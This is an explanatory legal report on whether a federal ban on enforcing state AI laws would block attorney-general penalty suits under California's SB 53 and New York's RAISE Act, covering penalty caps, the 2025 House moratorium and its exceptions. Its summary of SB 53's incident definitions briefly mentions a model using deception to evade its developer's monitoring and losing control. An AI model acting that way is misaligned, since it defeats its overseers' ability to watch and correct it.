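# Whether a federal ban on enforcing state AI laws would stop attorney-general penalty suits under California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

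## What are SB 53, the RAISE Act and the proposed ban on enforcing state AI laws?

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act regulate the companies that build the most powerful AI models. Both laws require these companies to publish their safety procedures, follow them, and report serious safety incidents to the state. If a company fails to comply, the attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, can bring a penalty action, which is a civil lawsuit seeking a money penalty. In May 2025, before either law existed, the US House of Representatives passed a bill that would have barred states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed that provision, and as of December 2026 Congress has not enacted a similar ban. Congress could consider one again, and it is unclear how a ban on enforcing state laws, rather than on having them, would affect a statute whose main sanction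 is a lawsuit by the state.

### Whom the two laws cover and what they require

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, classifies companies first by the computing power used to train their models and then by revenue. The statute, reprinted in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Anyone who trains such a model, or starts to, is a frontier developer. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had over $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

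The law targets catastrophic risks, which it defines as foreseeable and material risks that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over a billion dollars of property damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute in particular ways, such as by giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or by evading its developer's control.

SB 53's central duty is for large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a frontier AI framework. This document describes how the company tests its models for dangerous capabilities, what it does about the results, and how it guards the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft. The company must review the framework every year and, within 30 days of any material change, publish the new version with a justification. The company sets its own risk limits and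 must follow them; SB 53 itself does not fix a level of risk above which a company may not release a model. Every quarter, or on another reasonable schedule they set, large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally.

Other duties apply to every frontier developer, whatever its revenue. With each new frontier model, it must publish a transparency report covering matters such as the model's intended uses and the restrictions on them. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part. Every frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. Such incidents include loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, and a model's use of deception to get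 around its developer's monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Frontier developers must also not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

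In SB 53's findings, the California legislature acknowledged that the major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily, but said that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. Much of what SB 53 added was therefore legal compulsion, which is what an enforcement ban would target.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025. On 27 March 2026 she signed an amendment, negotiated with lawmakers, that brought it much closer to California's law. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a client alert by the law firm Wiley Rein, the final version has the same computing and revenue thresholds as SB 53 and borrows its language on frameworks and transparency reports. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred, or of learning enough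 to reasonably believe that it has, a much shorter deadline than California's. Reports go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which may also write further rules. Large developers must file a statement with that office identifying themselves and, if they are privately held, everyone who owns 5 percent or more of the company. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, so as of December 2026 there are no violations to penalise.

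Both laws already let a state agency designate a federal rule on incident reporting, and a developer that chooses to follow that rule counts as complying with the state's own. In California, the federal rule must be at least substantially equivalent to the state's, and a developer that opts in and then breaks the federal rule violates SB 53. The states chose to defer to federal rules in this way, whereas federal preemption does not require their consent.

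### Removing a law and forbidding its enforcement

Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law. It rests on the Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution, which makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land". *Federal Preemption*, a Congressional Research Service primer (Adkins and Pepper, 2023), distinguishes two forms. In express preemption, a federal statute or regulation explicitly overrides state law. In implied preemption, courts infer that Congress meant to override state law, for instance from the structure of the federal statute.

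An example shows why the wording matters. Suppose a large frontier developer discovers a critical safety incident on 1 March and has not reported it to anyone by 17 March. If no federal law applies, the company has violated SB 53 and the attorney general may sue. But if Congress had barred states from requiring AI developers to report incidents, the reporting requirement would be a displaced duty, meaning one that federal law has removed, and the company's failure to report would not be a violation.

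The House instead passed an enforcement ban, which forbids states to enforce certain laws but does not say that they may not enact or keep them. Read literally, it leaves the company owing the report and in breach of the law on 17 March, but protects it from a lawsuit while the ban runs. The statute becomes a dormant law, which stays on the books and still imposes duties but temporarily cannot be enforced by the state. The company may notice little difference during the ban, but once it ends, only a dormant law leaves an old violation that an attorney general might pursue.

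Commentators in 2025 did not always distinguish a ban on enforcing state AI laws from a ban on the laws themselves. Jessica Melugin of the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, wrote in the Washington Examiner's *State-level AI regulation would be blocked by House-passed Trump agenda bill provision* that the measure would block enforcement of existing AI laws and prevent new ones from going into effect. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank opposed to the measure, said its aim was to "nullify existing and future state efforts" against harms from AI. Both may have been right about what the sponsors wanted, but their descriptions went further than the text, whose operative words were only that no state "may enforce" such laws. Much of the legal argument depends on whether a court would read those words that narrowly.

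Omer Tene, a partner at the law firm Goodwin, told Bracy in *House Commerce Committee floats 10 year moratorium on state level AI enforcement* that federal moratoriums are rare and have usually concerned narrow technologies that the federal government already regulates, such as commercial drones. This one covered a very broad technology and supplied no federal rules to replace the state ones. Tene also saw a tension with the Constitution's anti-commandeering rule, which lets Congress regulate private parties but not give orders to state governments as such. The provision is plainly open to that objection because its grammatical subject is "no state".

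### The House moratorium, May to July 2025

The House moratorium was Section 43201(c) of H.R. 1, the tax and spending package that Republicans named the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. Tech Policy Press' *(AI Moratorium) Artificial Intelligence and Information Technology Modernization Initiative* (2025), a legislative tracker entry, dates the provision to 11 May 2025. The House Energy and Commerce Committee advanced it two days later. Its drafters changed the text before the floor vote, and the version that passed, as quoted by the law firm DLA Piper, applied to laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models and systems "entered into interstate commerce". *Proposed moratorium on state level AI regulation heads to US Senate*, a report from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, describes another change, an exemption for state laws that impose criminal penalties. The penalties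 in SB 53 and the RAISE Act are civil. The House passed the package on 22 May by 215 votes to 214.

H.R. 1 moved through Congress under budget reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a bill by simple majority, without the 60 votes normally needed to end debate. Under the Byrd Rule, every provision in such a bill must bear on the budget. An instruction to states about AI laws, with no funding attached, would be hard to justify under that rule. On 5 June the Senate Commerce Committee released a version that bound states only if they took money from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment Program (BEAD), a federal fund for internet infrastructure. On 21 June the Senate parliamentarian found that the provision could stay in the bill. Senators therefore fought over a funding condition rather than the flat prohibition that the House had passed.

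Senators struck the moratorium on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. Hung (2026) treats the vote as a clear rejection of the federal effort. The margin supports that reading but may overstate senators' opposition to preemption itself. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who had cosponsored an amendment to the provision, turned against both the amendment and the moratorium. The Center for American Progress (2025) quotes her as saying that the provision could let large technology companies continue to exploit children, creators and conservatives, and that Congress should not block state laws until it had passed preemptive federal legislation on online safety and privacy. A bill that included such protections might have won more support in the Senate.

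Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act was law at that point. New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, but Hochul did not sign it until December. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. How the House moratorium would have affected the two laws is therefore a hypothetical question, but a well-defined one, because the text covered "any law or regulation" of the described kind and made no exception for laws that states might pass later. The ten-year ban was to start on the day the federal act became law. President Trump signed the rest of H.R. 1 on 4 July 2025, so if the House wording had survived, both state bills would have become law during a ban lasting until July 2035.

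### Where things stand in December 2026

No ban on enforcing state AI laws is in force, and no federal action against those laws since the Senate vote has been a statute. *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), published by the trade news site Broadband Breakfast, lists the main actions. Executive Order 14365, which Trump signed on 11 December 2025, told the U.S. attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of the BEAD money. A White House legislative framework followed on 20 March 2026. In July, the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a policy statement that would treat some state AI laws as impliedly preempted. Alan Butler, who heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, has argued throughout that neither the president nor the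 commission has the power to override state AI laws alone. The courts have not settled the question. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI sued over Colorado's AI Act, but Colorado rewrote the act before any judge ruled.

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November 2026 elections and take control in January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that they won at least 259 House seats, against 173, and a 56 to 44 majority in the Senate. A co-author of the FRONTIER Act, the leading House bill on the subject, is already rewriting it so that it would displace only state laws weaker than its own.

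The annual defence bill is the outgoing Congress's last chance to pass a ban on enforcing state AI laws. It passes every year, so it attracts unrelated provisions. In November 2025, House Republican leaders were considering using the defence bill to preempt state AI laws, according to the Center for American Progress's *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*. Eastland reported in early December, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, that negotiators on this year's bill had agreed to add three measures on exports of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Neither she nor Lau and colleagues reported any clause on state AI laws in the package, but negotiators had not yet released the final text, so one could still be added.

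A comprehensive federal AI law does not look close either. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that at a panel on 1 December, Butler and the Utah legislator Doug Fiefia both doubted that one would pass within a year. Matt Schruers, who leads a technology trade association, expected some movement but questioned how comprehensive it would be. Still, proposals for temporary bans keep appearing. A House discussion draft of 2026, the Great American AI Act, contained a three-year freeze on state AI laws. *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against it in June.

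If Congress passed a ban worded like the House moratorium, its effect on the two laws would depend on three questions. Would the ban block an attorney general's suit for penalties? If so, would the state law itself remain valid, so that a company could still violate it? And would a law that the attorney general could not enforce with penalties still deter anyone?

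## How do the attorney-general penalties in the two laws work?

Each law sets out its main penalties in one short section, and the two sections overlap almost word for word. California's is section 22757.15 of the Business and Professions Code, reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*. New York's is section 1427 of the General Business Law, and the New York State Senate's *§ 1427. Violations* (2026) gives the amended text. Under both, a large frontier developer is liable for a civil penalty if it fails to produce a compliant document, makes a misleading statement, fails to report an incident or breaks its own frontier AI framework. California caps the penalty at $1 million per violation. New York caps it at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

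### Which companies face a penalty

Both sections apply only to large frontier developers. The revenue test counts affiliates, so a small AI lab owned by a big technology company is likely to qualify, while an independent lab that had $400 million in revenue last year does not, no matter how powerful its models are.

Such a lab still has the reporting and honesty duties that SB 53 places on every frontier developer. The New York State Senate's *§ 1421. Transparency requirements* (2026) and Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1422* show that New York's law imposes them too. But if the lab loses control of a model, someone is injured, and the lab tells nobody, it has broken both laws, yet neither attorney general can seek a penalty from it under these sections.

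California's SB 53 places lighter duties on companies below its $500 million revenue threshold, but the final penalty section includes no sanction for violating them. This gap appeared late in the drafting. The version that legislators considered in July 2025 regulated only "large developers", then defined by computing power alone, and attached a civil penalty to any violation. By September they had added the revenue threshold and the lighter duties. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, told a hearing that smaller enterprises would "still have a more limited obligation", according to a CalMatters transcript.

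New York's law covers only models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state, and it exempts academic research at accredited colleges. SB 53 has no express territorial limit, so the law firm Morrison Foerster suggests in *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* that it may reach developers outside California. But SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency, so a company with such a contract might raise the conflict as a defence.

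### What the attorney general has to prove

The broadest ground for a penalty is failure to publish or send a compliant document. This covers the frontier AI framework, any materially changed version of it, the transparency report for each new model, and the periodic summary of risks from internal use. Because the document must be "compliant", a company that published a framework would still be in violation if it omitted a required topic, such as how the company secures unreleased model weights. A vague framework is somewhat riskier in New York, where frameworks must describe "in detail" how the company "handles" each topic, than in California, where they need only describe how the company "approaches" it.

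New York's list of documents could also grow. The New York State Senate's *§ 1429. Rulemaking authority* (2026) allows the new office in the Department of Financial Services to consider further reporting and publication requirements. If the office adopted any, a company that ignored them would probably face the same penalty, since section 1427 covers any document required "under this article". No California agency has a comparable power under SB 53.

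Large developers may not make materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, how they manage it, or whether they are following their framework. Statements made in good faith are exempt only if they were also reasonable, so a developer can still be penalized for a sincere but careless claim.

For unreported incidents, the penalty sections refer back to the reporting rules, including their deadlines. A California developer that reports on the twentieth day, when the deadline is the fifteenth, has probably failed to report "as required". The theft of a model's weights is not by itself a critical safety incident in either state if no death or bodily injury results, so a developer incurs no penalty under the incident-reporting rules for not disclosing it. The July version of SB 53 covered theft without injury, but legislators later narrowed several kinds of incident to those that cause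 actual harm.

A developer can be penalized for breaking its framework only if it fails to do something the framework promises. For example, skipping outside testing before a release can lead to a penalty if the developer promised such testing, but not if it never did. This gives companies some reason to write cautious, general commitments, although they must still address all ten topics that the laws prescribe. They may also change their frameworks. If a new model fails one of the developer's own safety thresholds, the laws do not forbid the developer from revising the threshold and releasing the model, but it must publish the revised framework with a justification within 30 days. Neither law directly addresses whether a company accused of a breach could defend itself by saying that it had already changed the framework internally and still had time to publish the change.

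Neither section requires the attorney general to show that the company acted deliberately or that anyone was harmed, except where harm is part of the definition of an incident. New York's section says a developer may still argue that another person or factor was responsible for harm from a catastrophic risk or incident. That argument would have limited use in a penalty action, because a company can fail to file a report no matter who caused the accident, but it might still help persuade a court that the violation was less severe.

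A few duties on large developers are not on the list of violations that carry penalties. Both laws require these developers to review their frameworks at least once a year and to keep unredacted copies of redacted documents for five years. A company that did neither would break the law but face no penalty under these sections, unless its own framework contained the same commitment.

### Who can sue, and how the state finds out

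In California, only the attorney general may sue to recover the penalty, which excludes private citizens and other public lawyers, such as district attorneys. New York's penalty section has much the same effect. It provides that the attorney general "may bring" the action and that nothing in the RAISE Act creates a private right of action, meaning a right for individuals to sue over a violation. California employees who suffer retaliation for reporting dangers can bring their own suits, but under the Labor Code rather than the penalty section.

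Each attorney general must file a civil lawsuit and prove the violation before a company can be fined. They may have to learn of the violation from someone else, because developers send their incident reports to other agencies. An earlier version of SB 53 sent these reports to the California attorney general, but the enacted law sends them to the Office of Emergency Services, which may forward them to appropriate state agencies. In New York, the Department of Financial Services office that receives the reports must consider forwarding them to the attorney general but does not have to do so.

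If a company conceals an incident, neither agency will have a record of it unless someone else reports it. Both laws let members of the public report incidents, and SB 53 also protects certain safety employees who go to the attorney general.

### How large the penalties can be

The million-dollar figures are maximums. Wiener told the hearing that the bill would "establish a penalty of $1 million per violation", but under the statute the amount depends on the violation's severity and can't exceed $1 million. New York also links the amount to severity. Neither section defines severity or lists factors for judging it, such as the violation's duration or the company's intent or size. The maximum also doesn't rise with the harm caused. If a developer ignored its own framework and a disaster resulted, the cap for that one violation in California would still be $1 million, or 0.2 percent of the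 revenue threshold for a "large" developer.

Suppose a large frontier developer covered by both laws publishes no framework, later makes one misleading statement about catastrophic risk, and then fails to report one critical safety incident. If each failure is a single violation, the maximum penalties are:

| Violation, in order of date | California | New York |
|---|---:|---:|
| No framework published | $1 million | $1 million |
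| Misleading statement | $1 million | $3 million |
| Incident not reported | $1 million | $3 million |
| Total | $3 million | $7 million |

The two states could both sue, so the company's total exposure would be $10 million.

These totals depend on two assumptions that the statutes don't settle. One, for New York, is that a "subsequent" violation means any later violation. A company could argue that the higher cap is for repeat offenders and so applies only after a court has found a first violation. If a judge agreed, the New York maximum in this example would fall to $3 million.

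The other assumption is about how violations are counted. Neither section has a rule for counting violations when a failure continues, so a framework missing for 30 days could be one violation or 30. Counting by the day would raise the maximum for the missing framework alone to $30 million in California and $88 million in New York ($1 million for the first day and $3 million for each of the other 29). An attorney general could argue that the duty to have a published framework applies every day. The company could reply that it failed to publish a single document, and that a court can account for the delay by treating the violation as more severe. The company's reading seems more natural, and it has extra support in New York because the legislature expressly wrote a daily penalty into the next section of the same law.

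### New York's separate penalty of $1,000 a day

The Department of Financial Services office imposes that daily penalty and doesn't need a lawsuit to do so. Under the New York State Senate's *§ 1428. Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a current disclosure statement and paid its share of the office's running costs. The company must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if ownership of the model or any other reported information changes materially.

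If a company does not file, or files false information and fails to correct it, the office may impose a penalty of $1,000 for each day the failure lasts. It must first give the company notice and a hearing. It may also charge an amount equal to any unpaid share of costs. The section provides only for these payments and gives the office no express power to shut a model down, although the filing duty resembles a licensing rule. The daily penalties are small compared with those the attorney general can seek. A company would have to go without a filing for 1,000 days, about two years and nine months, before they reached $1 million.

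The office's penalties are in addition to any others under the RAISE Act. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* counts the disclosure statement among the documents whose absence lets the attorney general sue. On that reading, a missing filing could cost a company $1,000 a day in penalties from the office and up to $1 million in court, or up to $3 million if it was not the company's first violation. The statute seems to support this reading, although it uses the word "filing" for the statement, while section 1427 refers to documents that a developer must "publish or transmit".

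The office cannot fine a company for making a false statement about catastrophic risk, failing to report an incident or failing to follow its own framework. Those violations remain with the attorney general. The office's power to penalise is therefore much narrower than it might seem from Morrison Foerster's description of it as overseeing enforcement of the whole law.

### How legislators reduced the penalties

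Both states started with much higher caps. California's SB 53 followed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. His veto message nevertheless called for "severe consequences for bad actors" that were "clear and enforceable". SB 53's civil penalty was at first unspecified, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 16 July 2025. The analysis said that committee amendments would "flesh out" enforcement.

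Legislators had set a maximum penalty of $10 million and then cut it to $1 million by the committee's next hearing on the bill, on 11 September. The second analysis from the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53* (2025), lists the cut among several changes meant to address opponents' concerns. Other changes removed independent audits that would have begun in 2030 and added the exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. The AI developer Anthropic supported the bill, and the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, opposed it.

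New York cut its penalty caps by the same proportion. The version that Governor Hochul signed in December 2025 allowed up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. The 2026 amendment reduced these to $1 million and $3 million. It repealed the original article and enacted a new one, as the bill text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* shows, and the new penalty section adopted California's list of violations.

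The change also renumbered the law, which can mislead anyone looking up the penalties. They used to be in section 1422, which now contains the incident-reporting rules. Counsel Stack's *§ 1422* (2026), an entry in an online legal database, still shows the old text with the $10 million and $30 million caps.

The old section also allowed the attorney general to ask for "injunctive or declaratory relief". An injunction is a court order to do something or to stop doing it, while a declaration settles what the law requires without ordering anything. Section 1427 and California's section mention neither. If a developer refuses to publish a framework, the penalty sections let the attorney general seek money but do not expressly allow a request for an order to publish one. Other laws might supply that power, since SB 53 and the RAISE Act both preserve remedies under existing law. New York's clause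 is in the New York State Senate's *§ 1424. Duties and obligations* (2026).

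## Would the 2025 House moratorium have barred a penalty suit?

The House moratorium would almost certainly have barred a penalty suit under either law. Its main sentence forbids states from enforcing their own laws regulating AI models, and suing to collect a penalty is clearly enforcement. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act fits the moratorium's two exceptions, which cover laws that help companies deploy AI and provisions that carry criminal penalties. The words "civil liability", which drew much of the attention in 2025, matter less than they seem to because they appear only in the conditions for the deployment exception.

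### The main sentence

Section 43201(c)(1) of *H.R. 1*, as the House passed it, provides that "no State or political subdivision thereof may enforce" certain laws for ten years from the date of enactment (a political subdivision is a city, county or similar body). Only the attorney general can bring a penalty action, and an attorney general who sues to recover a penalty for the state is acting as the state.

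The bill does not define "enforce", so it is unclear whether the word covers, for example, an official's letter to a company. But it is hard to think of a meaning that would exclude a penalty suit, in which the attorney general asks a court to find that a company broke a statute and to impose the statute's penalty. *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws*, a staff paper from Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, also focused on enforcement. It concluded that the measure would stop states from enforcing their AI laws but not from passing them, though it doubted that states would pass laws they could not enforce.

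The ban covers "any law or regulation of that State or a political subdivision thereof", so it would apply to both statutes and to any rules that New York's Department of Financial Services wrote under the RAISE Act. The words "of that State" were added the day before the floor vote, in a batch of amendments that the House Committee on Rules' *Providing for Consideration of the Bill (H.R.1) to Provide for Reconciliation* (2025) presents as technical. Without those words, a literal reader could have concluded that the ban also stopped states from enforcing federal AI rules, a power that Congress sometimes gives to state attorneys general.

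The state law must also be one "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. The bill defines an AI model as a software component that uses computational, statistical or machine-learning techniques to turn inputs into outputs, which easily covers frontier models. It does not define "regulating". Frazier and Thierer (2025), who supported the moratorium, noted in *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* that dictionaries and judges disagree about the word. They still thought it would cover at least laws that set AI-specific standards for design, performance, data handling or documentation. The frameworks and transparency reports that SB 53 requires are a form of documentation.

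California could reply that a transparency law does not limit or restrict anything. SB 53 does not bar the release of a model at any level of risk, and courts often interpret a general phrase such as "otherwise regulating" in light of the narrower words before it. But the moratorium's exceptions treat a "documentation" requirement as a reason to keep a law within the ban, which makes little sense unless a law that requires documents can count as regulation. SB 53 also requires more than documents, because a company must follow the framework it publishes.

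Frazier and Thierer also discuss the presumption against preemption, a rule of interpretation under which courts hesitate to displace traditional state powers unless Congress clearly meant to. They thought it might lead courts to confine the ban to laws with AI as their direct subject, although lawyers dispute whether the presumption applies to express preemption. Even that narrower ban would cover SB 53 and the RAISE Act, provided the court also rejected the objection that these laws regulate developers and not models.

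The state might still have an argument in a few cases, because the main sentence of the ban covers only models and systems "entered into interstate commerce", a phrase the bill does not define. A model that a company sells nationwide clearly qualifies, but one that never leaves the company might not. If a developer failed to send California its summary of the risks from internal use, the attorney general could sue and argue that the model had never entered interstate commerce. The company would answer that the ban depends on what the law regulates, not on which model the suit concerns. The state would have a better chance if the court examined SB 53 provision by provision, as Cantwell's staff did with state privacy laws.

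### The exception for laws that help AI deployment

After the main sentence comes a "rule of construction", which lists the laws that states may go on enforcing. To qualify under its paragraph (A), a law must meet three conditions:

- **Purpose:** Its primary purpose and effect must be to remove legal obstacles to AI, to help people deploy or operate it, or to streamline procedures such as licensing so that they adopt it more easily.
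- **Requirements:** It must not subject AI to substantive requirements. The bill names several kinds, among them design, performance, "documentation" and "civil liability", and closes the list with any "other requirement". It allows a requirement that comes from federal law, or from a general law that treats comparable non-AI systems the same way.
- **Fees:** It must not impose a fee or bond unless the amount is reasonable and cost-based and comparable non-AI systems get the same treatment.

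The word "and" joins these conditions, so a law must meet all of them. SB 53 fails the purpose condition because legislators wrote it to make developers disclose and manage catastrophic risks. California might argue that public trust helps deployment, but that is at most a side benefit, and the condition concerns the law's primary purpose and effect. SB 53 also fails the requirements condition. It meets the fee condition because it charges developers nothing. The RAISE Act probably doesn't meet the fee condition, because it makes large frontier developers pay the running costs of a state office and does not charge the makers of other software.

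Some commentators, including Frazier and Thierer, treated the conditions as separate ways for a law to escape the ban. Zweifel-Keegan's *Policy analysis*, an IAPP article about an earlier draft, did the same and described laws that impose no fee or bond as exempt. Taken literally, this would exempt SB 53, but it would also exempt nearly every other state AI law, so the ban would have almost no effect. Zweifel-Keegan almost certainly did not intend this, because he also concluded that states could not enforce rules on the development of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as chatbots.

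A more plausible version would exempt any law that meets either the purpose condition or the requirements condition, if its fees are acceptable. This would protect many general consumer laws, as the moratorium's supporters wanted, but not SB 53, which fails both conditions. In *The AI Moratorium Could Gut State Tax Revenues*, the civil rights lawyer Brody (2025) took the stricter view of similar wording in the Senate version. Senator Ted Cruz's office then inserted an "or" in the Senate text, while the House text kept its "and".

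### What "civil liability" does in the text

To qualify for the deployment exception, a law must not impose any of a list of requirements on AI, and "civil liability" is on that list. The list only helps to decide which laws are exempt. The prohibition comes entirely from the main sentence, so the phrase "civil liability" does not forbid anyone to sue.

Opponents often gave the phrase more weight. Haykel (2025), in *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation*, a paper for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, cites it as evidence that the proposal aimed to preempt civil liability, among other things. *Ten Years of Total Immunity*, an opponents' memo hosted on the Senate Commerce Committee's website, argued that the exceptions showed an intention to block civil claims, including wrongful-death suits by private citizens. It is hard to say whether the ban would cover private suits,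 because it restricts only what a "State" may enforce. A penalty suit does not raise this question because the state's attorney general brings it.

California might argue that a penalty is not a "civil liability requirement", but that would not exempt the suit from the moratorium. The argument is reasonable, since a requirement tells a company what to do, such as publish a framework, and a penalty is the remedy when it doesn't. "Civil liability" could also refer only to rules that make a company compensate the people it harms. But even if the drafters had left out "civil liability", SB 53 would still impose documentation requirements, and the penalty would still enforce them.

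The same is true of the other grounds for a penalty. A duty to report safety incidents is an "other requirement" if it is not a documentation requirement. A duty to follow a framework may be a design or performance requirement, depending on what the company promised. If it is neither, it is also an "other requirement". The rule against misleading statements does not come from a generally applicable law, because it applies only to frontier developers, although it looks more like ordinary consumer protection. A suit under a general consumer statute would raise a separate question.

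California could also argue from SB 53's deference to federal rules. If a developer had opted to follow a federal incident-reporting rule, the state could say that federal law imposes that requirement. But the rest of SB 53 would still contain state requirements, and its primary purpose would still not be to help companies deploy AI.

The words "civil liability" would matter more for a statute that made developers pay for harm caused by their models but did not require them to write, report or test anything. If a court treated the purpose and requirements conditions as alternatives, those words might be the only reason the ban would cover it.

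### A suit over an unpublished framework

Suppose Congress had enacted the House wording on 4 July 2025. In March 2026 a large frontier developer releases a new model to customers across the United States without ever having published a framework, and in September the California attorney general sues for $1 million. The company raises the ban as a defense. A court would probably reason as follows:

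1. The attorney general is suing on California's behalf, so a "State" is acting.
2. The suit seeks the penalty that SB 53 prescribes for violating SB 53, so California is enforcing its own law.
3. September 2026 falls within the ten-year period, which runs until July 2035.
4. SB 53 regulates AI models, and the company sells access to this one across state lines.
5. SB 53 requires documents and is not mainly meant to help companies deploy AI, so the deployment exception does not apply.
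6. Failing to publish a framework carries only a civil penalty, so the criminal-penalty exception does not apply.

The court would have to dismiss the suit unless it found the ban unconstitutional. It would not need to decide whether the company had broken SB 53 or how severe the violation was. A New York suit would fail in the same way, because the RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, more than eight years before the ban would have ended.

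### Could a state add criminal penalties?

Paragraph (B) exempts a provision of state law "to the extent that the violation of such provision carries a criminal penalty". A spokesperson for the House Energy and Commerce Committee told the IAPP that the changes to the text followed talks with consumer protection groups and were meant to address the enforcement of laws on child sexual abuse material and to avoid weakening criminal penalties for AI abuses.

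The penalties in SB 53 and the RAISE Act are civil, so this exception does not cover them. Cantwell's staff applied the same distinction to state deepfake laws. They expected criminal penalties for spreading deepfakes to survive, but listed Arizona's civil penalty for deceptive deepfakes of political candidates among the measures states could not enforce.

A state could probably have made some use of the exception by rewriting its law. The ban restricted only enforcement, so California could still have passed a statute making it a misdemeanor for a large frontier developer to fail to publish a framework. A prosecution for that offense would have fit the exception, which set no minimum fine or sentence.

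It is less clear whether the new crime would also allow the attorney general's civil suit. A company would argue that the words "to the extent" preserve only the criminal prosecution, which fits the spokesperson's account of why the drafters added them. The state would argue that the exception allows enforcement of the "provision", not just of the criminal penalty, so if breaking the provision is a crime, the state may also enforce it by civil suit. The state's reading fits the grammar better, and the presumption against preemption, if a court applied it, would also favor that reading.

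Even on the state's reading, the phrase "to the extent" would probably limit which violations the attorney general could sue over. If California made only knowing failures a crime, the attorney general could bring a civil suit against a company that deliberately withheld its framework, but not against one that carelessly left out a required topic.

Adding crimes would have had drawbacks. Prosecutors must prove a crime beyond reasonable doubt, a much higher standard than in most civil cases. The Constitution also forbids states from punishing conduct that was not a crime when it happened, so the new offense could cover only failures after the amendment. And both legislatures had cut their caps on civil penalties by 90 percent to reach the present figures, which suggests they had little interest in criminal penalties.

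### How the House changed the committee's text

Descriptions of the moratorium often quote the version that the Energy and Commerce Committee advanced on 13 May 2025. Hung, for instance, quotes it as the bill's original wording. The text that passed nine days later differs in several ways:

| Subject | Committee text | House-passed text | Effect on a penalty action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose laws | "any law or regulation" | Laws "of that State" or its subdivisions | None |
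| Kind of law | "regulating" AI | "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI | Probably none |
| Interstate commerce | Not mentioned | AI "entered into interstate commerce" | Possible argument about models used only internally |
| Ten-year period | At the end of the sentence | Directly after "may enforce" | Clearer that the period limits enforcement |
| Deployment exception | Four conditions joined by "and" | Three conditions joined by "and" | None |
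| Criminal penalties | No exception | Exception | None unless the state makes violations crimes |

The change to the deployment exception supports the view that a law must meet every condition. In the committee text, removing legal obstacles and streamlining procedures were separate conditions, so a law apparently had to do both, and few laws would. The House text combines them into a single condition with "or" but keeps the "and" before the fee condition. If the drafters had wanted all the conditions to be alternatives, they could have used "or" there too.

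The criminal-penalty exception was a late addition, which Tech Policy Press' *US House Passes 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Laws* attributes to lawmakers on the Rules Committee. The article describes the measure as otherwise largely unchanged, which is a fair description as far as SB 53 and the RAISE Act are concerned.

### How supporters and opponents read it

Supporters and opponents of the moratorium largely agreed that it would cover laws like these. Frazier and Thierer used the pending RAISE bill as an example of why Congress should act, since its reporting and audit requirements would add to developers' costs. Haykel, who opposed the moratorium, wrote that it would curb laws that impose design, documentation or performance requirements on frontier AI, and cited the same bill. Cantwell's staff listed a California law that makes developers of generative AI publish information about their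 training data. That law closely parallels SB 53 because both require disclosure without forbidding a company to release a model.

Supporters' agreement on this point is stronger evidence than opponents' claims, because opponents had an incentive to make the ban sound broad, while supporters were defending it against the charge that it went too far. Both sides were discussing a stricter RAISE bill than the one New York now has. In July 2025 the Carnegie Endowment (2025) described the bill as barring the release of models that posed certain risks, and the amended law has no such bar. But Frazier and Thierer's complaint was partly about reporting duties, which New York kept.

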